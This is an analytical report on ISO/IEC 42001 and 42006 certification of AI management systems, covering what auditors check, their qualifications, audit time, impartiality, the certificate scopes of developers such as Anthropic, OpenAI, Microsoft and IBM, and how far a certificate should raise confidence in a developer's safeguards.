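ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires auditors to determine whether the management system is effective enough for the client to reasonably expect to achieve its objectives. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires them to determine whether the client has achieved the objectives it set for its AI management system, and to ensure that the client has identified the necessary controls "based on the risk assessment". The common summary that auditors check only that a process exists and that staff follow it therefore understates what the rules require.

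To grade a failure, auditors must form some view of whether the management system can still produce its intended results, because a nonconformity is major if it affects that ability.

Suppose Birch's objective is to detect and ban 95% of users who seek help with weapons. Its staff scan conversations every day, as the plan requires, but Birch's own trials show that the scans catch only 40% of these users. Under the rules on effectiveness, an auditor should record a nonconformity, probably a major one, even though staff followed the plan, because the system cannot meet Birch's objective. A certificate is therefore meant to be evidence that the process can meet the developer's own objectives.

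If Birch had set its target at 40%, the same monitoring would pass. The auditor's duty to look for necessary controls would not prevent this, because Birch's own risk assessment and risk criteria determine which controls are necessary. To judge adequacy, an auditor would need a limit set outside the company, and probably much deeper access to the models.

An objective to avoid catastrophe is also hard to audit, even for an auditor who accepts the developer's objectives, because it leaves almost no evidence of whether the developer is meeting it. A company that promises to answer complaints within a week, by contrast, can show hundreds of answers. A record without catastrophes barely distinguishes a safe developer from a much more dangerous one. A developer with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year would have about a 97% chance of completing a three-year certificate without one,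 and a developer ten times as safe would have a 99.7% chance.

An auditor therefore has to rely on indirect measures, such as the results of dangerous-capability tests or the share of harmful requests that monitoring catches. The developer chooses most of these measures and produces the figures. A good auditor can ask whether a test measures what it is supposed to, but answering that requires technical knowledge that the process rules do not supply.

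Birch cannot choose its legal duties, but a certificate would not be a finding that it had met them. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires auditors to determine whether the management system is able to ensure that the client meets its legal and contractual requirements. It adds in a note: "A management system certification audit is not a legal compliance audit." An auditor could check that Birch has someone who tracks its duties under California's SB 53 and a process for meeting them.

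When evidence suggests an "immediate and significant risk", for example to safety, the audit team leader must report it to the client and, if possible, to the certifier. This duty would apply if an auditor learned that Birch was about to release something dangerous. The certifier can then change the audit or stop it. It generally may not warn anyone else, because it must keep information about the client confidential unless the client consents in writing or the law requires disclosure.

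### Who is qualified to audit

How well auditors can judge effectiveness depends on their qualifications, for which ISO/IEC 42006 sets minimum requirements. Each auditor needs professional education or training equivalent to university level, and at least four years of full-time practical work in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI. Each must also have completed at least 24 hours of training that included audits of AI management systems.

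New auditors must also have experience auditing management systems, though this can be in another field, such as quality or information security. In the previous five years, they must have spent at least ten days on audits, or taken part in at least three audits, under the supervision of a more experienced auditor.

A data protection specialist with one year of AI-related work could meet these minimums. The team as a whole must know much more, including machine learning, software development, risk and impact assessment, data quality, bias, and every control in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001. It must also be able to trace signs of incidents that seriously harmed people back to the relevant parts of the management system. These requirements are demanding for an audit of a bank's lending software, for example.

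None of the listed subjects is dangerous-capability testing, biosecurity or loss of control. More general requirements could cover them, because each auditor must know the risks of the client's business sector and the certifier must define the expertise needed for the client's technical area. However, the examples of technical areas are fields such as language processing and image recognition, and applications such as fraud detection and healthcare. The rules allow a certifier to hire a biosecurity expert to advise its auditors on a frontier developer, but do not clearly require it.

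The team leader must have taken part in every stage of at least three management-system audits, under an experienced auditor who has conducted at least three audits against ISO/IEC 42001. Few people could meet that condition when the market was new, so ISO/IEC 42006 allows a transition period of up to two years after its year of publication, 2025. Until the end of 2027 at the latest, three audits against ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, can replace the three against ISO/IEC 42001.

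The substitution makes some sense, because someone who has audited information security will know how to examine access controls, which matter a great deal for protecting a powerful model's weights from theft. But that experience is little help in judging whether a test of a model's biological knowledge is any good.

Certificates issued before July 2025, including Anthropic's, predate all of these requirements. ISO/IEC 17021-1 already required certification bodies to set competence criteria for each type of management system, but there was no published international minimum for AI auditors. An early certificate may still reflect an excellent audit, but readers have less reason to assume so. Later surveillance and recertification audits can apply the newer rules to clients certified before they existed.

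CEN is still adopting ISO/IEC 42006 as a European standard. Its draft, *prEN ISO/IEC 42006* (2026), was open for public comment from 11 August to 10 October 2026.

### Advice the auditor cannot give and records the client can withhold

An auditor who had designed Birch's management system would have a reason to find it satisfactory. ISO/IEC 42006 therefore forbids certification bodies from providing their ISO/IEC 42001 clients with consultancy on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management. They may not carry out a client's internal audits either, and the rule expressly applies even if they call the work an inspection or an assessment.

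The general rules also separate certification from recent consulting work. If a consultancy related to the certification body has advised a client, a recognised safeguard is for the certifier to wait at least two years before certifying that client. Individual auditors can wait a similar period before auditing a client they have advised. ISO/IEC 42006 also prohibits certifiers from outsourcing the audits, although they can contract with individual auditors.

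Certifiers must stay independent of their clients, so they may teach public courses only if the information is generic, and may visit a client before an audit only to settle the scope and see whether the client is ready. During the audit, they can identify opportunities for improvement but cannot recommend a specific solution. An auditor who had seen a much better dangerous-capability test at another developer could tell Birch that its own test did not meet a requirement, but could not recommend the better one.

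Confidentiality is a harder problem, especially for frontier developers. Before the audit, the certification body must ask whether the client will withhold relevant information as confidential or sensitive, such as source code, raw data, or records of how well controls work. The certifier then decides whether it can audit the system adequately without this material. If it cannot, it must tell the client that the audit will not go ahead until they agree on access.

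Birch might have good reason to withhold the detailed results of a biological weapons test, since they could help someone build a weapon. It could instead show the auditors a summary, the dates and the signatures. The auditors could use these to establish that the test took place and that the executive saw the results. Without the details, they would find it much harder to judge whether the test was strong enough to meet Birch's own objective.

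The certification body decides whether to accept such limits, though its accreditation body may later check that decision. A certificate must identify its scope, its dates and the version of the SoA it is based on. It does not have to list the records that the client kept from the auditors, so two certificates could look alike even if one audit team saw far more than the other.

### How much time auditors have

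ISO/IEC 42006 bases the minimum length of an audit mainly on the number of people who work on the client's AI systems, including contractors. Part-time workers count as fractions of a full-time employee. An organisation with several AI roles needs more audit time than one that only uses AI. The audit firm Sensiba reproduces part of the standard's table. The last column below assumes an eight-hour day and uses the largest headcount in each band.

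| People in AI-related work | Auditor days, AI producer | Auditor days, several roles | Hours per person, several roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 6.5 | 5.2 |
| 16–25 | 7 | 9.5 | 3.0 |
| 46–65 | 10 | 13 | 1.6 |
| 86–125 | 12 | 16 | 1.0 |
| 126–175 | 13 | 17.5 | 0.8 |

A client with 126 to 175 people and several roles receives 17.5 auditor days, or 140 hours, which works out to between 48 and 67 minutes per person. A team of three could finish in about six working days. The total has to cover the examination, reporting, and discussion within the team.

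Auditors do not interview everybody, so an hour per person only illustrates the scale. Dividing the time by subject is more informative. Even if auditors spent all 140 hours on the 38 controls in Annex A, and none on the main clauses or the report, they would have less than four hours per control. Testing models for dangerous capabilities would be one subject among many, although auditors can give more attention to the riskiest parts.

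Audit time also grows much more slowly than headcount. Between the smallest and largest bands in Sensiba's table, the maximum number of people rises from 10 to 175, while the number of days less than triples. Each doubling of headcount adds about three days within the table, which stops well below the size of a large developer. If that pattern continued, an organisation with 2,800 people in AI-related work would need around 30 auditor days, or about five minutes per person. This is a rough extrapolation, and the real requirement could be higher or lower.

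NSAI, Ireland's standards body, says it adjusts the starting figure for audit time by a percentage after scoring factors such as the complexity of the AI systems, high-risk uses, regulated sectors and the involvement of third parties. A frontier developer should score highly on several of these. Surveillance and recertification audits have their own time rules, set out in separate parts of the annex in the final draft of ISO/IEC 42006. The yearly surveillance audit need not cover the full management system, so it will usually involve less work than the first audit.

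Certifiers may combine an AI audit with an audit against another standard, such as one for information security. They must show that the combined audit meets every requirement for the AI certificate and that combining the audits has not reduced the quality of the AI audit. If a developer runs one integrated management system, a combined audit means that auditors don't have to examine the same internal audit programme twice.

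A few weeks would probably not be enough for outsiders to form an independent view of a frontier model's dangers, even if the auditors were the right specialists. The time allotted is better suited to the task the rules set, which is to sample a company's records and practices. In that time a competent team could find a missing test report or a safeguard that plainly fails to meet the company's target, but it would have trouble discovering that a sophisticated, well-documented test measured the wrong thing.

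### Who pays and who checks the auditor

Birch chooses and pays its certification body. ISO/IEC 17021-1 acknowledges that this is "a potential threat to impartiality". A certifier that fails too many clients may lose business to a more lenient competitor, and the rules allow a client to transfer its certificate to another body. Auditors may also become too trusting of people they meet every year, which the standard lists as a separate threat.

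Several rules are meant to resist this pressure. The people who carry out an audit cannot make the certification decision. Certifiers must assess conflicts of interest, examine their own finances for undue pressure and consult a balanced group of interested parties, which can include consumer organisations and regulators. Schellman's *ISO Business Policy* describes an independent committee that safeguards the impartiality of the firm's certification work. None of these measures changes who pays the certifier, and certifiers have issued certificates under older standards that they should not have issued.

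Certifiers also need insurance or equivalent cover, in proportion to their clients' revenue, for injury, property damage and financial loss. This might encourage caution, since insurers prefer careful customers. But ISO/IEC 42006 specifies that the cover is for damage from organisational failures to comply with ISO/IEC 42001, not for product liability, so a certifier would not be insuring Birch's models.

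A stronger defense of the system is that accreditation bodies audit the auditors. In NABCB's checklist for document review, the certifier states which of its procedures meets each requirement, and NABCB's assessors mark it as compliant or not and add comments. Accreditors' staff may also attend audits as observers, and the certifier's clients have to accommodate them.

Accreditation is a check on bad practice. An accreditation body can discover that a certifier employs unqualified auditors, allows too few days for an audit or sells advice to its clients. Losing accreditation would hurt the certifier's business, at least where customers insist on accredited certificates. But the rules that accreditors enforce set no limit on catastrophic risk, so an accreditor could find no fault with Birch's audit even if nobody had asked whether Birch should have released the model.

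Accreditation for this standard is also new. In Japan, the accreditation body ISMS-AC (2026) opened its programme on 8 July 2025, the day after ISO/IEC 42006 was published, and accredited its first two certification bodies on 14 January 2026. UKAS accredited the British Standards Institution the same month. By the end of 2026, none of these certifiers had completed a full three-year cycle under the new rules.

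Outsiders have little opportunity to check the auditors' work. The certification body gives the client an audit report that covers nonconformities and evidence on effectiveness, and must keep it confidential unless the client releases it or the law requires disclosure. It must tell anyone who asks whether a certificate is valid, and give the client's name and location, the standard and the scope, although it can limit access in exceptional cases, such as for security reasons. Schellman publishes a directory that also shows suspensions.

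## Which model developers hold certificates, and for what

Audit reports normally stay with the client, so outsiders who want to know what auditors examined have to start with the certificate's scope. CEPA names six large certificate holders. Three of them, Amazon's cloud business (AWS), Google and Microsoft, obtained certification for "parts of their AI operations". If those parts are a transcription service and an office assistant, the certificate may have little to do with the most dangerous models the company works on.

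### Reading a scope statement

ServiceNow, which sells software for automating office work, is not a frontier developer, but its announcement is a useful example because it includes a full scope statement. In the main text of *ServiceNow achieves ISO certification for its AI management system*, Elmer (2025), the company's general counsel, tells customers that the certification "validates that ServiceNow AI capabilities meet rigorous standards". Elmer is more careful in a footnote, writing that the certification "is limited to" the AI management system (AIMS) supporting ServiceNow AI.

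The auditors certified the arrangements "supporting" ServiceNow AI, rather than the product itself. The footnote also includes agents, tools and utilities that use "internally developed and third-party AI models". For a third-party model, auditors could check how ServiceNow chose its supplier and what it does with the model, but they would have had no reason to ask the supplier how it trained or tested the model.

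ServiceNow claims the roles of AI producer and AI provider, since it builds and sells AI products. It does not claim the role of AI customer, so the scope probably leaves out AI tools that its staff use only for their own work. The footnote cites version 1.0 of the statement of applicability (SoA), dated 22 August 2025, which is the list of controls the auditors worked from. Without access to that list, a reader cannot tell whether ServiceNow adopted, for example, the control on reporting concerns.

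Certificates use similar wording. The certification body A-LIGN (2025) issued one to the software company Automation Anywhere for products "delivered to AAI customers", including "Custom homegrown models and third party LLMs". The Danish company Auditdata holds a certificate that instead covers its own use of AI for software development, for consulting and "for internal organizational processes". A frontier developer could therefore include internal use in its scope statement.

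A company can also have more than one management system, each audited separately. Oracle announced that Schellman had certified several of its systems, including one for cloud AI services and another for health services. A hospital using Oracle's health services would therefore be relying on a different audit from a user of its speech software, although it would be true to tell both that Oracle is certified.

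The certifier Schellman says in *Understanding Your AI Role in ISO 42001 Certification* (2024) that, in its experience, organisations generally scope their certifications around "customer-facing systems/services" because customers are usually the ones who ask for certification. Organisations can choose a broader scope. But a bank that buys access to a model mainly wants to know how the developer runs that service, and has much less reason to ask about a model that only the developer's researchers can use. A developer that certifies only what its customers ask about may therefore leave out internal models, where some catastrophic risks first arise.

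### What the six holders have stated

The table shows what the six companies state on their announcement and product pages. "Not stated" means those pages omit the detail, which may still appear on the certificate.

| Holder | Announced | Certification body | Stated scope | Stated role | Access to documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | November 2024 | Schellman | Four named services at first; the certificate has the current list | Not stated | Certificate through the AWS console |
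| Google Cloud | December 2024 | Not stated | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app | Not stated | Certificate on an international register |
| Anthropic | January 2025 | Schellman | "Our AI management system" | Not stated | Certificate on its Trust Center; copies on request |
| Microsoft | March and July 2025 | Mastermind | Named products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot and Azure AI Foundry Models | Not stated | Certificates and audit reports on its Service Trust Portal |
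| IBM | By October 2025 | Schellman | AIMS of the Granite language models | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI | Not stated | Not stated | Consumer and business AI products and models | Producer and provider | Not stated |

Schellman certified at least three of the six, so what these certificates show depends a good deal on how that firm audits. The AWS, Google Cloud and Anthropic certificates, and Microsoft's first, also predate ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems.

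Patil's *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023* lists Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe as the services AWS's certification originally covered. Textract, which extracts text from documents, and Transcribe, which turns speech into text, have no obvious connection with mass casualties. Bedrock has more of one, because customers use it to reach powerful models from several developers, but Amazon does not decide how another company trains its models. AWS's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* describes the certification as covering its AI management process "over a specified scope of services" and refers readers to the certificate for the list.

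*Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified* (Manfra, 2024) announced Google's certificate without stating its scope. Google Cloud's page on ISO/IEC 42001 gives part of the scope, naming Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app. The app is a consumer chatbot, so the certificate covers more than Google's products for businesses. Neither page mentions Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models. Google's management system might include the teams that train and test Gemini, or it might treat the finished model as supplied by another part of the company. In the second case, auditors could check how the app team accepts a new model without meeting anyone who had tested it for dangerous capabilities. The rules for certifiers would still require the risk assessment to cover the app's dependence on the model.

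### Products that run on someone else's model

Microsoft's certificates also cover named products. Bell (2025) announced the first in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification*, for the company's office assistant and its chat version. In July, Microsoft (2025) announced certification for Security Copilot and for Azure AI Foundry Models, which lets business customers use many developers' models. Microsoft specifies that Foundry Models includes OpenAI's models on Azure. The Polish technology site CentrumXP counted eight certified Microsoft products in 2026, including GitHub Copilot, which helps programmers write code, and Copilot Health.

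One model can therefore come under several certificates. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test*, Microsoft 365 Copilot now runs on OpenAI's GPT-5 by default and offers Anthropic's Claude models as an option. Microsoft reviews the security and privacy of outside model providers before adding their models. A customer who chose Claude in Copilot might count two certificates, Microsoft's for the assistant and Anthropic's for its AI management system. Microsoft's auditors could examine the supplier reviews, but Anthropic made the decision to train and release Claude. If the scope of Anthropic's certificate did not include that decision, neither certificate would cover it.

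Help Net Security also reports that an independent auditor "recertified" Copilot for a second year, with no nonconformities and no suggested improvements. Collab365's *Microsoft 365 Copilot passes another AI governance audit* calls the same event a surveillance audit and dates it to March 2026. "Surveillance audit" fits better because the certificate was only a year old, so the audit may have been less complete than "recertified" suggests.

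AWS reported no findings from its surveillance audit in November 2025, and IBM reported no nonconformities from its first audit. These results are consistent with well-run management systems, but companies are more likely to publish a clean result than a list of failures, and stage one gives clients a chance to fix problems before the main audit. These announcements are therefore weak evidence about how often auditors find serious faults.

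### IBM's certificate for a family of models

IBM's certificate has the clearest connection to model development. Gauthier and Leist write in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* that it covers the AI management system for IBM's Granite language models, which anyone may download and adapt. The certification process took less than three months. IBM must have been certified by 15 October 2025, when Nemko Digital's *IBM Granite 4.0* (2025) discussed the certification.

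Schellman certified the system IBM uses to manage its Granite 4.0 models, not the models themselves. A certificate whose scope names models can easily be mistaken for a certificate for the models. TechRepublic's *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI* makes this mistake when it states that the Granite 4.0 models "are ISO 42001 certified".

One of the Granite 4.0 models has 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), far fewer than a frontier model. So the certificate scope that most clearly includes model development covers a model family that is far from the most likely source of a catastrophe. A management system also has limited control over a model after release. IBM can keep improving its own procedures, but it cannot recall the copies of Granite that other people have downloaded or make those people follow its monitoring plan.

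### OpenAI's broad scope and thin record

OpenAI states the broadest scope of the six. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* describes an AIMS "covering OpenAI’s consumer and business AI products and models" in the roles of producer and provider. This appears to include both ChatGPT and the models behind it, which makes the scope much more relevant to catastrophic risk than one that lists cloud services.

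The evidence that OpenAI holds a certificate is weaker. On the same page, OpenAI writes that it maintains "certifications" for information security and privacy, but for AI it writes only that it maintains a management system, which a company can do without hiring an auditor. A badge further down reads "ISO 42001 Certified", and CEPA includes OpenAI among the holders, so OpenAI probably holds a certificate. But the page gives no certification body, date or certificate number, which would help an outsider look it up.

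Two other OpenAI pages don't help either. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on 28 July, shows which of ten products are in scope for six audit programmes, none of which is for ISO/IEC 42001. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* lists four ISO standards on security and privacy, but not the AI standard. The portal also offers a document titled "ISO SoA", without specifying the standard. The document probably concerns information security, because ISO/IEC 27001 also requires an SoA and the portal includes a notice about OpenAI's certificate against that standard.

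These omissions are weak evidence that OpenAI lacks a certificate or has let one lapse, because both pages are about security and privacy. But they make the broad scope harder to check. The July matrix shows that OpenAI's information security certificate covers Codex, the company's coding assistant, but customers have no similar table for the AI certificate.

The scope statement is also ambiguous, because "consumer and business" may describe the models as well as the products. If it does, a model that OpenAI had not yet offered to consumers or businesses might be outside the scope, even if OpenAI's researchers used it every day. If the phrase describes only the products, that model would be in scope.

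### Anthropic's certificate

Anthropic gave more detail about its certificate, including the certification body and where to find the document. The announcement does not quote the scope line, but it describes policies for designing, developing and deploying AI systems, as well as testing to verify that the systems behave as intended. That suggests a scope wider than customer service or running a finished product.

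An Anthropic help article suggests a narrower scope. It lists the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate among credentials for "our commercial products such as Claude for Work and the Anthropic API", and sends users of Anthropic's consumer plans to a separate article. This could reflect a limit in the certificate, or just how Anthropic organises its help pages. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) has an entry for ISO/IEC 42001, created or renewed on 21 October 2025. The entry describes the standard but does not give Anthropic's scope or SoA.

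To settle the matter, an outsider would need to see the scope line on the certificate. According to Anthropic's announcement, the issued certificate can be found on its Trust Center, while according to the help article, readers can request copies of compliance documents there.

### Who can see the documents

These arrangements mostly serve customers. AWS customers can get the certificate through the console they use to manage their cloud services. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* directs readers to its portal for audit reports as well as certificates, which is more than the certification rules require. Google points to IAF CertSearch, an online register of certificates, where non-customers are more likely to find the certificate.

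None of the six has announced that it publishes its SoA for AI. Microsoft has come closest. *Microsoft leads the way earning CSA STAR for AI 42001* (Vaiti, 2025) describes a document that explains how the company's practices for Microsoft 365 Copilot meet each control in Annex A. A reader could learn from it, for example, what Microsoft offers staff who want to report a concern. But the document is Microsoft's own account of its practices, and it covers an office assistant. An outsider would learn much more from a similar document about how a frontier developer trains and releases its models than from a certification badge.

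Even a fully public certificate can provide little assurance. Google publishes its ISO 9001 quality management certificate, in which the certifier, EY CertifyPoint, warns that the document does not express "any form of assurance on the performance of the organization". EY CertifyPoint gives the limits of sampling as a reason, and these limits apply equally to audits of AI management systems.

### Developers missing from the list

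CEPA's list does not include Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot, and it names Google Cloud rather than Google DeepMind. CEPA does not present the list as complete, so a developer missing from it may still hold a certificate. Schellman's article on roles mentions Google DeepMind and Mistral only as examples of AI producers, not as certificate holders.

A company can also cite the standard without holding a certificate. In its frontier safety framework, xAI (2025) "references" ISO/IEC 42001 alongside a risk framework from the US standards agency NIST and practices from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. xAI considers these sources in annual reviews and uses them to shape its tests and safeguards. It does not claim in this passage that it meets the standard's requirements or that an auditor has checked. Studying a standard may well improve a developer's work, but outsiders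 must rely on the developer's own account of how closely it followed the text.

xAI's framework does include something that ISO/IEC 42001 leaves out, which is numerical limits. To deploy a system, xAI requires its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on an internal test about biology and chemistry. On MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure, it requires a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2.

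If xAI adopted these limits as its risk criteria and sought certification, auditors could compare its models' measured rates with them. A model with a dishonesty rate of 55% would fail xAI's own rule, and auditors should record a nonconformity if xAI released it. A model with a rate of 49% would still pass, because certification would make xAI's limits easier to enforce but wouldn't tighten them.

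### Training, internal use and release decisions

For catastrophic risk, an outsider would most like to know whether the scope includes training models, using them internally before release, and deciding under the frontier safety framework whether to go ahead. The next table separates what the companies' public statements suggest from what they leave open. "Not shown" means that the published wording doesn't settle whether the scope includes an activity, not that the scope excludes it.

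| Holder | Training | Internal use of unreleased models | Decisions under a safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Suggested by its reference to developing AI systems | Not shown | Not shown |
| OpenAI | Suggested by the producer role and the word "models" | Not shown | Not shown |
| Google Cloud | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Microsoft | Not shown for the underlying models | Not shown | Not shown |
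| AWS | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| IBM | Strongly suggested by a scope that names its language models | Not shown | Not shown |

The evidence is strongest for training. Schellman explains that producers include organisations that design, build or train models, so OpenAI would struggle to claim that role for its models while excluding all the work of making them. Its scope might still include the team that prepares a model for release but leave out earlier experiments. For AWS and Microsoft, a list of products does not show whether training is covered. A scope must include the significant processes relevant to the AI systems it covers, and training a model that a listed product relied on could count as one if the company did the training itself.

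It is harder to tell whether a certificate covers a developer's internal use of its models. A research model that supports none of the products on AWS's or Microsoft's list is probably out of scope, but neither list explicitly excludes such models. OpenAI claims the roles of producer and provider, and neither obviously describes a company whose own engineers use an unreleased model to write code. Auditdata's certificate, by contrast, begins with the words "Use of Artificial Intelligence". The absence of a user role from OpenAI's claim is only weak evidence that internal use is out of scope, since OpenAI could treat that use as part of developing and testing a model. Schellman also advises companies that are both customers and providers to concentrate on the provider role, so a short list of roles may reflect an auditor's advice.

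No company's public statement says that its certificate covers decisions made under a safety framework. Anthropic comes closest with its remark about building on the Responsible Scaling Policy. This could mean that the policy is part of the AIMS, so auditors can hold Anthropic to it, or that Anthropic already had experience writing safety policies when it prepared for the audit. The announcement does not show which reading is right, but the first would make the certificate considerably more informative about catastrophic risk.

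A developer could remove most of this doubt with a one-sentence scope statement that covers "the training, internal use and release of general-purpose AI models, including decisions under the company's frontier safety framework" and cites a public Statement of Applicability (SoA). Auditors would then have clear grounds to ask for the records of those decisions, and outsiders would know that auditors had those grounds.

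## Whether the certificate separates stronger from weaker developers

Even with an ideal scope statement, a certificate is evidence of good safeguards only to the extent that developers with good safeguards are more likely to hold one than developers with bad safeguards.

### How far a certificate should move an outsider's opinion

Under Bayes' rule, an outsider who learns that a developer holds a certificate multiplies their prior odds that some claim about the developer is true by a likelihood ratio. The ratio is the chance that the developer would hold a certificate if the claim were true, divided by the chance that it would hold one if the claim were false.

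posterior odds = prior odds × P(certificate | claim true) / P(certificate | claim false)

The prior odds are the odds before the outsider learns of the certificate, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The probabilities in the examples below are invented, and each example starts from even odds (1 to 1, or 50%) unless stated otherwise.

Suppose an outsider is 50% confident that a developer has a documented risk process. A developer with such a process might have a 0.9 chance of holding a certificate. A developer without one might still have a 0.2 chance, for instance because its certificate covers a different part of the company. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.2, or 4.5, so seeing a certificate raises the outsider's confidence to about 82%.

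Now suppose the claim is that the developer's safeguards against catastrophe are adequate. A developer with adequate safeguards might again have a 0.9 chance of holding a certificate. But a developer with inadequate safeguards might have a 0.8 chance, because it could be well organised and keep good records while accepting a great deal of risk, like the hypothetical Birch. The ratio is then only 1.125, and confidence in the claim rises from 50% to about 53%.

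Someone who trusts auditors more might put the second figure at 0.6, which would raise confidence to 60%. For confidence to return to 82%, certification would have to screen out four in five developers with inadequate safeguards, and auditors have no set limit on catastrophic risk to judge developers against.

How much outsiders learn from a certificate also depends on what they already believe. Leading developers publish long documents about their risk processes, and SB 53 requires large ones to do so. Someone who was already 95% sure that a developer had a documented process would become about 99% sure on learning of its certificate. The certificate is strongest as evidence that a documented process exists, but that is what outsiders least need help confirming about the largest developers.

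For the claim that staff follow the process, the ratio depends on how often they would be breaking it if the claim were false. In the earlier sampling example, an auditor who checked five of 40 releases had a 76% chance of missing the two that the developer had not tested. Suppose every developer that follows its rule gets a certificate, and every developer the auditor catches is refused one. The ratio is then 1 / 0.76, and confidence that the developer never skips its tests, rather than skipping two, rises from 50% to only 57%. If the alternative were a developer that skipped half its tests, the auditor would miss all the untested releases about 2% of the time, and confidence would rise from 50% to 98%. A certificate is therefore much better evidence that a developer doesn't skip tests routinely than that it never skips them. Both confidence figures are too high, because a developer that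 is caught can correct the fault and still get its certificate.

The same arithmetic applies to a missing certificate. With the figures of 0.9 and 0.8, 10% of developers with adequate safeguards and 20% of the others would lack a certificate. Learning that a developer had none would halve the odds that its safeguards were adequate, lowering confidence from 50% to 33%, a bigger change than a certificate could produce. But this result depends on nearly every developer getting certified. If only 30% of developers with adequate safeguards and 25% of the others held a certificate, a missing one would lower confidence only to about 48%.

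Those lower figures seem closer to the current situation, since many well-known developers are not on CEPA's list of certificate holders. A developer may be missing from the list because its customers have not asked for a certificate, or because CEPA did not mention the one it holds. If certification becomes routine, the lack of a certificate will be a stronger reason to question a developer.

### Who finds a certificate hard to get

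Economists study such credentials as signals. A credential can reveal a quality that outsiders cannot see, but only if the credential is harder to get for organisations that lack that quality.

Suppose a certificate would bring any developer $10 million in extra sales. If certification costs a careful developer $1 million and a reckless one $2 million, both will get it, and customers will not be able to use it to tell them apart. The certificate would separate them only if it cost the reckless developer more than $10 million, or if auditors turned that developer away.

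Certification mostly involves assigning duties, writing procedures and keeping records. A disorganised company finds this harder than an organised one, so the certificate probably separates the two. It also favours companies with more money. Bologa expects large companies to absorb the cost of meeting several overlapping standards, while small vendors "may struggle with the cost and complexity of hiring consultants and auditors" (CEPA).

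The quality of a developer's safeguards against biological weapons has much less effect on what it pays for a certificate. Strict promises also expose a developer like Alder to more audit findings, so the likelihood ratio for adequacy could fall below 1. It is more likely to be slightly above 1, because a company too disorganised to pass an audit would probably also struggle to run good safeguards.

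### The case for relying on certificates and the case against

Anthropic wrote that its certification provides "independent validation" of its framework for managing risks. Bologa argues more modestly that certification gives nervous corporate customers evidence that someone outside the company has examined how it manages AI.

Independent examination is valuable because most outside critics can see only what a developer publishes. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve published frameworks for the nonprofit SaferAI. They acknowledge they may underrate a company with strong practices and sparse documents, or overrate one that makes detailed commitments and then breaks them. Without independent auditing, they write, outsiders cannot distinguish these cases. A certification auditor can ask for the dated records that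 would distinguish them, but the auditor gives the findings to the developer, so outsiders learn only that the developer passed.

Certifiers also argue that certification improves the companies that go through it. According to DNV's *Navigating AI Governance and Assurance*, a structured approach forces a company to think before it acts and to keep assessing its performance. DNV sells certification audits, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument is reasonable. A manager who has to sign for a risk will probably give it more thought, and a regulator investigating an accident can start from who signed and when. The developer must also correct its faults, knowing that an auditor will return within a year to check.

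These benefits do not depend on the certificate being informative. If certification made every developer slightly more careful, it would reduce risk without helping anyone tell more careful developers from less careful ones.

Customer pressure gives companies a reason to seek certification where no law requires it. Bologa quotes Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, an AI video company, who says standards "gave us structure around AI-specific risk management, data security, and privacy". Customer pressure is probably weakest for catastrophic risk. A bank has good reason to pay more for a model that will not leak its data, because the bank would suffer the loss, but much less reason to pay for a lower chance of a pandemic, since nearly all the victims would be other people.

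The main argument against relying on the certificate is that it can give false reassurance. Bodkin and colleagues describe the standard as auditing whether processes exist, which suggests how this could happen, and Bologa warns that a certificate does not guarantee that Claude cannot be misused. Some promoters are less careful. DNV lists demonstrating "the trustworthiness of an organization's AI systems and processes" among the standard's objectives, although the rules for certifiers forbid clients to suggest that a certificate covers the systems. In the illustrative figures, a reader who mistook evidence of a documented process for evidence of adequate safeguards would be 82% confident when only 53% was justified.

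A certificate is better evidence that staff follow the process than a company's unsupported word, because an auditor has at least checked. It does not show that the process is adequate, and a reader who overestimates a developer's safeguards may stop asking for better evidence.

Critics could also object that certification diverts effort into paperwork. The fees are trivial for a frontier developer, but preparing for an audit takes the few employees who understand dangerous-capability tests away from testing models. However, a well-run developer would keep most of the necessary records anyway, and much of the audit concerns other staff. This objection seems stronger for small companies than for frontier developers, for which false reassurance is the more serious problem.

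### How developers score in independent ratings

If certificates separated stronger from weaker developers, certified companies would tend to get better ratings from independent experts. Two recent ratings allow a rough comparison.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes the broader one, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), released in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. The institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators from public sources and a company survey. The experts chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). None of the indicators is an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so holding one did not directly raise a company's grade.

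Stelling and colleagues' rating is narrower. They scored the twelve safety frameworks from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave equal weight to how a company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them and governs the process.

| Developer | On CEPA's list of holders | Index score and grade | Framework score |
|---|---|---|---|
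| Anthropic | Yes | 2.66 (C+) | 34% |
| OpenAI | Yes | 2.28 (C) | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | Only through Google Cloud | 2.01 (C) | 20% |
| Microsoft | Yes | Not rated | 18% |
| Amazon | Yes, for AWS | Not rated | 18% |
| G42 | No | Not rated | 24% |
| Meta | No | 1.32 (D+) | 21% |
| Z.ai | No | 0.88 (D-) | Not rated |
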